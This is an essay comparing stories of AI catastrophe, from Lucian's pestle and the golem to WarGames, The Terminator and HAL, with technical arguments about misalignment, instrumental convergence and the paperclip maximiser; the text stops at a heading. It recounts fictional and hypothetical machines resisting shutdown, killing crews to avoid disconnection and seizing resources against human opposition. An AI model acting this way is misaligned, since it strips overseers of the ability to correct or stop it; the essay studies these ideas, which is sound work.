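# Stories of AI catastrophe and the technical arguments about AI risk

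## What is being compared when AI stories are set beside AI risk arguments?

Stories of AI catastrophe are fictions, thought experiments and forecasts in which an artificial intelligence (AI) brings disaster on its makers or on humanity. The older ones come from myth, literature and film. Since about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have used similar stories to explain a technical argument that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could do enormous harm even if nobody intended it. Their best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns everything within its reach into them.

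### Two plots

In the paperclip story, somebody gives a machine a limited task, and the machine pursues it literally, or so single-mindedly that it disregards everything else. It seeks more and more power and material, because these would get more of the task done, and the result is a disaster that nobody intended. Any story with this plot is a narrow-goal story, whether the servant is a computer, a robot or an enchanted object.

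The film *WarGames* (1983) is a familiar example. A teenage hacker breaks into an American military computer, mistaking it for a games company's, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and continues after the boy disconnects. Air defence officers mistake its simulated attack for real Soviet missiles, and the computer begins working out the launch codes for the American arsenal. In the last minutes, it simulates every version of the war, finds that none has a winner, and stops.

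In a revolt story, by contrast, a created being turns on its makers out of hatred, resentment or a wish to rule. *The Terminator* (1984) is the usual example. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) summarises its premise, in which a computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware, launches a nuclear attack, and then builds killer robots to hunt down the survivors. The film shares most of its elements with *WarGames*, including a military computer and a nuclear arsenal, but Skynet treats humanity as its enemy. The computer in *WarGames* is not hostile to anyone, and people would die only because they live where the missiles in the game land.

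The two types overlap somewhat. In Baker's account, Skynet attacks because it perceives humans as a threat, which is closer to self-defence than to hatred, and even a machine with a mundane goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off. Some AI disasters fit neither type. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity comes to depend on and worship a vast automatic system, and the catastrophe comes when the system breaks down.

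Revolt stories have a longer history than narrow-goal stories. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a write-up of four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces them from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*. It attributes the plot's success to storytelling's preference for conflict, the need for physical bodies to show on screen, and studios' preference for financing films that resemble earlier successes. A revolt also supplies an antagonist, usually one with a face, while a narrow-goal story has to draw its drama from a misunderstanding. The write-up notes that British newspapers use pictures of the Terminator even for articles about AI safety research.

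### From a single story to an imaginary

The Royal Society adopts the literary theorist Mieke Bal's definition of a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". This covers both fiction and non-fiction, including films, news pictures and thought experiments, and a narrative does not have to be true or even believed.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who work in science and technology studies, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 to describe how a nation's scientific projects fit its idea of itself. In their book *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff extended the term to companies, social movements and professional bodies, and redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Her definition also ties these visions to a shared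 understanding of a social order that advances in science and technology would make possible, and that would in turn support those advances.

A single story meets none of these conditions by itself, since one author can write it and no ministry or company has to act on it. Researchers have studied how a vision held by a few people becomes an imaginary, and *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviews 306 articles that use the concept. In Sweden, negative-emissions technologies, which are meant to take carbon dioxide out of the air, had the backing of technical experts and some policymakers, but the vision never caught on with the wider society and so did not become an imaginary. Narratives matter in this process because they tie a new vision to values that people already hold. In one of the review's examples, companies such as IBM and Cisco promoted the "smart city"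 with a story in which cities are in crisis and technology rescues them.

AI catastrophe is hard to call a sociotechnical imaginary, because the definition includes the word "desirable" and nobody desires the catastrophe. Research on technological refusal offers one solution, which a page of the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard describes under the name "reverse sociotechnical imaginaries". Its example is Austria, where a stable picture of the nation has formed around being free of nuclear power and genetically modified food. In the case of AI, the imaginary would be the world that avoided the disaster, for instance through an international agreement to halt or strictly control AI, and the disaster story would be the reason to want that world.

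*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the concept to AI risk. It compares the imaginaries of three groups: people who warn of human extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI development free from regulation, and critical scholars who prioritize present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Its evidence is one manifesto-style text for each group. Close reading of a manifesto can show what future its author wants and whom the author trusts to bring it about, but it cannot establish how many people share that vision or which institutions act on it. An imaginary differs from one author's vision because it is shared and institutions act on it.

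### Where the narrow-goal story sits among hopes and fears

The most widely used classification of AI narratives comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a related fear.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope can go wrong |
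|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: loss of one's identity | The enhancements that prolong life leave a person more machine than human |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Machines that take over the drudgery take over the jobs as well |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Artificial company is so agreeable that people prefer it to human company |
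| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | The power that protected its owners turns on them |

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) repeats Cave and Dihal's phrase that the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", meaning that whatever would fulfil the hope also makes the bad outcome possible. The Royal Society workshops reached a similar view from other material. Participants thought that whether people viewed the technology with hope or fear depended largely on perceived control over it, and an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

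Of the four fears, Uprising is the nearest to the narrow-goal story, because in both a powerful machine ends up working against the people it was supposed to serve. The fit is otherwise poor. In a narrow-goal story, the machine keeps doing its original job well rather than rebelling. The initial hope is usually different too. Cave and Dihal pair Uprising with Dominance, the wish for power over others, but the owner of the imagined paperclip factory only wants some work done for him, which is Ease. His story therefore combines the hope from one row of the table with the fear from another.

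"Control" can mean that a machine carries out its instructions, or that people get what they wanted and can stop the machine if they don't. Skynet's makers lose both kinds of control. In a story about a machine with a narrow goal, the machine still carries out its instructions, and the disaster happens because people lack the second kind of control. Using one word for both hides this distinction, which matters a good deal for the technical argument.

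The fit is bad partly because the classification sorts works by what people hope for and dread, not by what causes the disaster. One film can therefore fall into several rows. Baker, who applies the scheme to popular films, places *The Terminator* under both obsolescence and uprising, and finds all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*. The choice of works may also matter. According to Baker, Cave and Dihal used the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction still in print or regarded as classic, and non-fiction such as *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If big-budget cinema favours revolts, a list of box-office successes will contain many of them. The categories also describe narratives of the English-speaking West and may not apply to Japan, where fiction more often presents robots as friends.

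The same looseness affects public opinion research that borrows the scheme. When Cave and colleagues put the eight narratives to a sample of the British public, they described Uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Because this wording includes no motive, it could fit both a fear of resentful killer robots and a fear of AI with a badly specified goal, so the answers don't distinguish between them.

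### The argument the stories illustrate

The technical argument is about what could cause an AI catastrophe. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train or tell an AI system to pursue a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. An imperfect proxy is one possible cause of misalignment, a difference between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A misaligned system able to secure those means against human opposition would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

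The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate people, but people easily slip into the language of revolt when they retell it. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI. MIRI writes that an AI might wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise the AI's objectives as ones that "would likely be centered around maximizing control and resource acquisition". Their summary turns control and resources from means into the AI's final goals. An AI whose goal is control is a would-be ruler, and belongs in a revolt story. Instrumental convergence instead describes an AI that gathers resources because they help it make paperclips or pursue some other goal, which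 belongs in a narrow-goal story.

### Three separate questions

Comparing AI stories with AI risk arguments involves three separate questions: whether a story is plausible, whether the argument it illustrates is sound, and how the story affects its audience. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

Plausibility concerns whether the events could happen as told. It is implausible that a schoolboy with a telephone line could bring the world to the edge of nuclear war, as happens in *WarGames*. Each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong, so a vivid story is often less likely than a vague one based on the same idea. Plausibility also changes with the technology. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many AI narratives dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away" from becoming real. That judgement was about the AI of the time and has to be revisited as systems change.

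Whether an argument about AI risk is sound depends on its premises and inferences, including whether proxies diverge from what people want when a capable system pursues them, and whether very different goals would lead to the same dangerous means. A story can show at most that a sequence of events is conceivable, not that it is likely, and a silly story does not refute the reasoning behind it. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that the investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), associates critics of AI with dystopian tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator. This may succeed in making the critics look foolish, but it does not address their premises, particularly if their argument was never about a revolt. The opposite mistake is to feel that a gripping account of the paperclip maximiser is evidence.

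The effects of AI stories can be studied through surveys, experiments and political history. A story can change behaviour whether or not it is plausible. Cave and Dihal note that perceptions of AI "quite detached from the reality of the technology" can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. That influence may be harmful or helpful. The Royal Society warns that false fears may draw debate away from present problems such as biased automated decisions, or lead to rules that stifle useful work. But some participants at its own workshop on nuclear power said that frightening stories had done some good by helping to build a concern for safety into the culture of the people who ran the technology. These are recollections from people close to the debate, not measurements, but they are enough to show that a story's plausibility does not settle whether it does harm. Evidence of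 harm would also not settle whether the argument behind the story is wrong.

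## Where does the story of the servant who obeys too literally come from?

The narrow-goal story is far older than computers. Its best-known ancient version involves a wish rather than a servant. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of about AD 8, the god Bacchus owes King Midas a favour and lets him choose a reward. Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants this, though he is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better. Twigs, stones and apples turn to gold, then bread and wine do too, and Midas begins to starve. He cannot cancel the wish himself, so he begs Bacchus for mercy, and the god sends him to wash the gift away in a river. The daughter who turns into a golden statue came much later, in Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century retelling for children.

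### Enchanted servants

The servant appears in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a satirical dialogue of the second century AD about people who believe in magic. One of them, Eucrates, recalls travelling through Egypt with a magician called Pancrates, who could dress up a broom or a pestle, say a spell over it and have it fetch water, buy food and cook. Eucrates hides and overhears the three-syllable spell. The next day, while Pancrates is out, he tries it on the pestle and tells it to carry water. It brings a jar, but when Eucrates tells it to stop, it keeps going until it has flooded the house, because he never learned the spell that turns it back into a pestle. He cuts it in two with an axe, and both halves go for water. Pancrates comes home, turns them back into wood, and disappears.

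Lucian's sceptical narrator thinks the story is nonsense. He scolds the old men for telling such stories in front of two boys, who he says will be afraid of every sound for the rest of their lives. People seem to have complained about what frightening stories do to their audience for as long as this plot has existed.

Goethe kept most of the story in his 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"). The apprentice, left alone, orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. Once the tub is full, he finds that he has forgotten the word that would stop it. He splits the broom with a hatchet, two brooms set off for the river, and only the master's return saves the house. Goethe's main addition is the boy's panic. In Richard Stokes's translation he calls the broom a "spiteful brute" and a "creature from hell", and the look on its face frightens him. He thinks the broom is rebelling,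 but it is still pursuing the narrow goal he gave it, and nothing else in the poem suggests that it feels anything.

Both servants understand their orders, but Eucrates and the apprentice never say how much water is enough. The servants respond only to spells, so shouting at them has no effect. Music and film made the plot famous. As The Jewish Press (2014) recounts, Paul Dukas turned the ballad into an orchestral piece in 1897, and Walt Disney cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice in *Fantasia* (1940). German speakers often cite the poem when someone, usually a politician, calls in allies he cannot control.

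### The golem

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. The folklorist Jacob Grimm published a version in 1808 that he attributed to the Jews of Poland. In it, the golem cannot speak, does the housework and may never leave the house. It grows every day, and its owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter of the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, which leaves the word for "dead". One careless owner lets his golem grow so tall that he can no longer reach the letter. He orders it to take off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him. The golem obeys him throughout, and he gets into trouble because he waits too long to shut it down.

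The most famous golem belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609. *Golem Revival* (Leviant, 2008) notes that neither Loew nor any of his contemporaries or disciples mentions it. The legend first appears in the early nineteenth century, with a golem that fetches water and chops wood. In 1909 a Warsaw rabbi, Yudl Rosenberg, published a book of golem stories that he passed off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (Leiman, 2002) traces most of the modern legend to this hoax.

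Storytellers have since put this golem into several different plots. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Golem (Jewish folklore)* describes versions in which it falls in love and rampages after being rejected, becomes less obedient each time Loew uses it, or carries out careless orders to the letter. The Jewish Press retells one story of the last kind, in which the golem is told to fetch water and causes a flood because nobody tells it to stop.

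The newspaper also repeats a report that Goethe got the idea for his ballad from the golem on a visit to the Jewish quarter of Prague. This looks doubtful, because Lucian's story already had the water, the axe and the two servants, and the Prague legend seems to have appeared only after Goethe wrote. The flood in the golem legend may even come from Goethe's ballad, since the older stories are mostly about the golem's size.

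### The monkey's paw

W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902, available on Project Gutenberg) is another story about wishes. A soldier back from India gives the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes. Mr White admits, "It seems to me I've got all I want," but his son Herbert suggests two hundred pounds, enough to pay off the house. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where Herbert works comes to tell his parents that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. They wish Herbert alive again, something knocks at the door in the night, and Mr White uses the last wish to send it away. The family can't take back a wish, and each attempt to repair the damage uses up another.

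The paw in "The Monkey's Paw" seems closer to a malicious genie than to the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", so the story is a weaker example of a narrow goal. An Indian holy man put the spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. If the paw were merely literal, the money could have come from a forgotten savings account. Instead it comes through Herbert's death, which suggests a power that wants to punish the wisher.

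### When the servant became a machine

From the 1940s, American science fiction magazines gave the role of the servant to robots and automatic factories. In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive the heat. Asimov's robots follow three laws in order of priority: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. One of the men gives the order casually, so it carries little weight, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's instinct for self-protection because he was expensive to build. There is danger near the selenium, so Speedy circles it at the distance where the weak order and the strong instinct cancel out, babbling as if drunk. One of the men walks out into the heat to endanger himself, so that the first law overrides the other two.

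Two settings that each made sense combined to produce behaviour nobody wanted, even though nobody had worded a wish badly. People still sometimes treat the laws as a serious proposal. Kanta Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, says "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

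Several writers then imagined machines whose task was to keep people safe. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) exist to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They guard people so thoroughly that they forbid driving, carpentry and most other activities with any risk, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953), flying machines detect and prevent murder, and learn from experience what counts as murder. They begin to protect animals from butchers and patients from surgeons, and eventually plants from farmers. They also conclude that switching off a watchbird is murder. The manufacturers respond by building a deadlier machine that hunts the watchbirds and also learns from experience.

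In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. The computer demands a link to its Soviet counterpart and fires missiles when the two governments try to cut it. It ends up ruling both countries and promising them peace. In an extract on Longreads, the writer Paul Ford notes that this kind of fear reached mainstream culture as researchers in the 1960s and 1970s began getting computers to recognise images and translate between languages.

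Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) is closer to the broom. A network of automatic factories, built to supply people during a war, keeps making and delivering goods after it ends, using up the raw materials the survivors need to make anything for themselves. The survivors get the factories to fight each other over a scarce metal. At the end, a damaged factory is firing tiny metal seeds into the air, each of which will grow into another factory.

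People fail to stop the servant for different reasons in the older and newer stories. Eucrates and the apprentice fail because they learned only half of the magic. In the machine stories, experts have often made the machine hard to shut down for a sensible reason. Williamson's inventor protected his robots' central computer so that nobody could turn them into weapons. The designers of Colossus sealed it off from saboteurs. In *WarGames*, the officers dare not unplug the computer because the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that an attack had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. These precautions are more believable than a forgotten magic word, and a reader in 1966 could have found real military planners worrying about the same trade-off between protecting a system and being able to stop it.

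### Revolt, labour and slavery

The revolt story grew out of an older worry about servants. Aristotle says in his *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. The god Hephaestus already has such help in the *Iliad*, from golden maidens who can think and speak. A slave-owner has reason to fear that his slaves have wishes of their own, but Goethe's apprentice is in trouble because his broom has none.

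The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has no job. Its maker abandons it, then breaks a promise to build it a companion, and it takes revenge by killing the people he loves. Samuel Butler moved the worry from creatures to machines in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people would end up serving them, much as horses and dogs serve people. This would happen without an uprising, as people came to depend on the machines and spent more and more of their lives looking after them. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

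Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) made the connection with labour explicit. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour, and Čapek's robots are artificial workers whom a company sells by the thousand. They come to resent their masters and kill almost all of humanity. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is a weapons system with no grievance about work, because nobody has exploited it.

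### Sorting the works

| Plot | What causes the disaster | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Literal obedience | The servant keeps doing its task after people have stopped wanting it | Midas (a wish in place of a servant), Lucian's pestle, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the water-carrying golem, "Autofac", *WarGames* |
| Protection that becomes tyranny | The servant keeps people safe by taking away their freedom | "With Folded Hands", "Watchbird", *Colossus* |
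| Revolt | The servant resents its makers, fears them or wants to rule | *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* |

Stories of literal obedience and stories of protective tyranny are both about narrow goals, but they differ in how attractive the goal is. Nobody wants endless water, so the apprentice quickly knows that something has gone wrong. People do want safety, and in "With Folded Hands" the neighbours welcome the robots.

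*Colossus* could go in either of the last two rows. The computer prevents war, as it was supposed to, but it also comes to enjoy giving orders. "Runaround" doesn't fit any row, because Speedy's trouble is a conflict between instructions and the story doesn't end in disaster.

HAL, the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the hardest to classify. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. The two astronauts who are awake shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips. He kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, saying the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it. If he means this, *2001* is a narrow-goal story. But he also seems proud of never having made a mistake, and he tells Bowman he is afraid while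 Bowman is disconnecting him. A viewer who thinks pride and fear are his real motives will see a machine killing to save itself.

Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, gives an explanation for HAL's behaviour that Kubrick left out. HAL's programmers had ordered him to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and his colleague, which conflicted with his basic commitment to accurate information. The strain caused his errors, which led the astronauts to consider switching him off. HAL had never slept and thought disconnection meant death. Clarke writes that HAL decided, without rancour, to kill the crew and meant to finish the mission alone. Like Speedy, the novel's HAL goes wrong because of a conflict between orders that nobody noticed in time. The film's HAL is more ambiguous, and since far more people know the film, they tend to remember him as a machine that turned on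 its crew.

### How Western is this canon?

Nearly all of these works come from Europe and the United States. Beth Singler, also quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that most AI narratives "are written for and by young, white men". The folk tales come from a wider area than the films. Lucian was born in Samosata, in what is now Turkey. The golem comes from Jewish tradition, and according to EBSCO, Jewish leaders resent casual use of the golem by people who know little about it. European tellers also often give dangerous magic a foreign origin, as with Lucian's Egyptian magician and the monkey's paw from India.

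Other traditions have stories about artificial servants and unwise wishes, but they don't always end the same way. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a brass horseman turns when a traveller rubs its hand and points the way to the City of Brass, exactly as its inscription describes. In the *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist text, an inventor shows King Mu a mechanical singer so lifelike that it winks at the royal concubines. The king is furious until the inventor takes it apart to show him the leather and wood inside.

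The Hindu story of the demon king Hiranyakashipu is closer to that of Midas. He obtains a promise that neither man nor beast will kill him, by day or by night, indoors or outdoors. Vishnu comes at twilight as a creature half man and half lion, and kills him on the threshold. The wording of the wish leaves a gap, as in the Midas story, but here Vishnu uses it to save the world from a tyrant.

Writers usually cite Japan as the example of a culture with friendly robots, and point to Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* as evidence. But Tezuka's *Metropolis* (1949) contains a robot uprising, so it is risky to generalize about a whole country. Cave and Dihal's survey uses English-language material, so it cannot show whether stories of the too-literal servant are rarer elsewhere.

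### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the folk tales into an engineering argument. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, Wiener rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believe this usually assume that they can always step in and change what the machine is doing. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer.

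Wiener thought a machine could escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it acted faster than they could work out what it was doing. If the sorcerer's apprentice had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, Wiener suggested, he might have drowned before he found the right page. Similarly, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set to produce as much as possible might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Wiener frequently gave speed as the most basic reason people cannot fully control a technology they have released.

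An off switch is not much use to somebody who doesn't know that it's time to press it. The factory owner has the means to end his problem all along but doesn't know that he has one, unlike Goethe's apprentice, who knows but can't end it. Wiener compared the factory owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who falls over because he can't sense what position his body is in.

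Wiener combined the problem of speed with the problem of the badly worded wish. He argued that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might meet the rules for victory while destroying the country. *WarGames* has almost the same plot. Its hero gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. Wiener had also used noughts and crosses, as an example of a game that people fully understand.

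Wiener made the link to folklore directly in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*. He wrote that magic is dangerous because it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected machines that learn to be just as literal. He compared military planners who leave the number of dead out of their definition of victory to the father in "The Monkey's Paw", who wishes for £200 without specifying that his son should survive and receives the money as compensation for his son's death.

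The book also explains why badly stated goals had done so little harm before. People normally pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He also thought that weak tools had protected people from their own vague instructions, and that better tools would remove this protection. He argued that fail-safe devices would help only against dangers engineers had already recognised. For translation and medical diagnosis, he proposed that an expert work alongside the machine and correct it from an early stage, which is slower than full automation but lets somebody notice mistakes.

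Wiener argued from examples and analogies, and the checkers program was the only working machine he could cite. He also mixed up the two plots. His tales of literal-minded magic included the one in the *Thousand and One Nights* about a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and whom a fisherman tricks back into his jar. That genie, like Skynet, is hostile rather than literal-minded.

Elsewhere in the *Science* article, Wiener compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he suspected that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome had really run their masters' affairs. This is a reason to expect machines to revolt, or at least to take over quietly. The argument about speed and purpose is separate and would hold even for a completely obedient machine.

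The comparison between golems and computers soon spread beyond Wiener. In 1965, the historian Gershom Scholem persuaded the Weizmann Institute to name its new computer Golem Aleph, according to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*. Much later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, noted that parts of the 1960 article closely match the forum's discussions of AI risk.

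Wiener's bottle factory looks like an early version of the paperclip maximiser, except that it ruins only its owner. It is also much easier to stop, because the owner could close it on the day he looked into the warehouse, and nothing in the example gives the factory a reason to prevent him.

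## Where did the paperclip maximiser come from, and what was it meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser, unlike Wiener's bottle factory, is far more capable than people and resists any attempt to shut it down. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published the example in 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, had mentioned a paperclip-making AI on a mailing list a few months earlier. By then, people who worried about AI were already discussing two similar examples, one about a mathematical proof and one about smiles.

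### Minsky's proof

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report the first in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Russell and Norvig give no date, writing only that Minsky "once suggested" this. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, Minsky warned more generally that people expose themselves to accidents when they leave a servant free to choose the means.

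The example was in use before 2003. According to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky discussed it in his 2001 essay *Creating Friendly AI*. The entry credits Minsky only with "possibly" having the idea. It also classes the example as a "Devil's Contract" problem, which has "diabolic" and "golemic" forms. These presumably correspond to the malicious monkey's paw and the merely obedient golem.

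Minsky's machine has a respectable goal, a proof that it could finish. The harm comes from what it uses up on the way. Others had imagined machines with sillier goals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with describing in 1970 how a superintelligent machine might pursue something "pointless".

### Hibbard's smiles

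The other example began as a safety proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that rules like Asimov's laws were bound to be ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. But Hibbard warned that a machine whose only value was a single number, such as average happiness, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

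Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list he had founded. He wrote that the machine could satisfy its values with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people. Hibbard quoted this in his answer, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), and argued that Yudkowsky had described a crude reflex rather than an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, food and friends, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Hibbard added that he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

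By 2006 the example used smiley faces instead of mannequins. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the outcome looks stupid only to people who know what the programmers wanted. Nobody gives the AI its code and asks whether the code is what the programmers meant, because "The AI *is* the code." He admitted that he had made the same error for some years, judging a machine's intelligence by human goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had thought it intuitively obvious that a superintelligence would not make the blatant mistakes of disaster scenarios,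 although he did not want anyone to rely on this. He was writing there about failures to achieve the machine's own goals, and a machine that values smiley faces has not failed in that way when it fills the galaxy with them.

Yudkowsky gave an example in *Magical Categories* (2008) in which programmers show an AI three smiles labelled as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled as negative ones. Years later, the AI comes across a molecular smiley face. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all the original labels, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces. The labels don't determine which rule the AI has learned, because the pictures didn't include a molecular smiley face.

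He also objected that even if the AI learned exactly what a human smile is, a powerful enough AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell a smiley from a face, but being able to tell two things apart doesn't stop anyone from liking both. People enjoy diet cola even though they know it contains no sugar. Yudkowsky's example still shows less than he wanted, because it establishes that training could leave a machine with the wrong rule but gives no particular reason to expect molecular smileys rather than human smiles. The outcome depends on how the machine learns, and machine learning has since turned out to be quite good at complicated concepts such as faces, although it is still hard to build a classifier that nobody can fool.

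Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but said his admission had made it moot.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in transforming human life through technology. He mentioned hostile AIs that amounted to "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain why an AI would have this goal, and he didn't present the idea as new.

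Bostrom presented his paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and it seems to have gone online in early August. Conference papers have to be submitted well in advance, so he may have written it before or after Yudkowsky's message. The paper's reference list includes two works by Yudkowsky, but Bostrom credits nobody with the paperclips.

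Yudkowsky believes that he came up with the paperclip maximiser first. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he described an AI filling space with molecules shaped like paperclips, and nobody seems to have produced one publicly. One could exist in the Extropians' discussions from before 1998, which Muehlhauser notes they had agreed to keep private.

LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, has changed its account of the idea's origin more than once. An early version of its *Paperclip Maximizer* said that Bostrom first described the idea. A later version traced it to conversations between the two men, and a still later one traced it to Yudkowsky's message. On the public evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the idea and Bostrom the first to explain it. Either could have got it from the other, or both could have got it from an unrecorded conversation.

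### What Bostrom used it for

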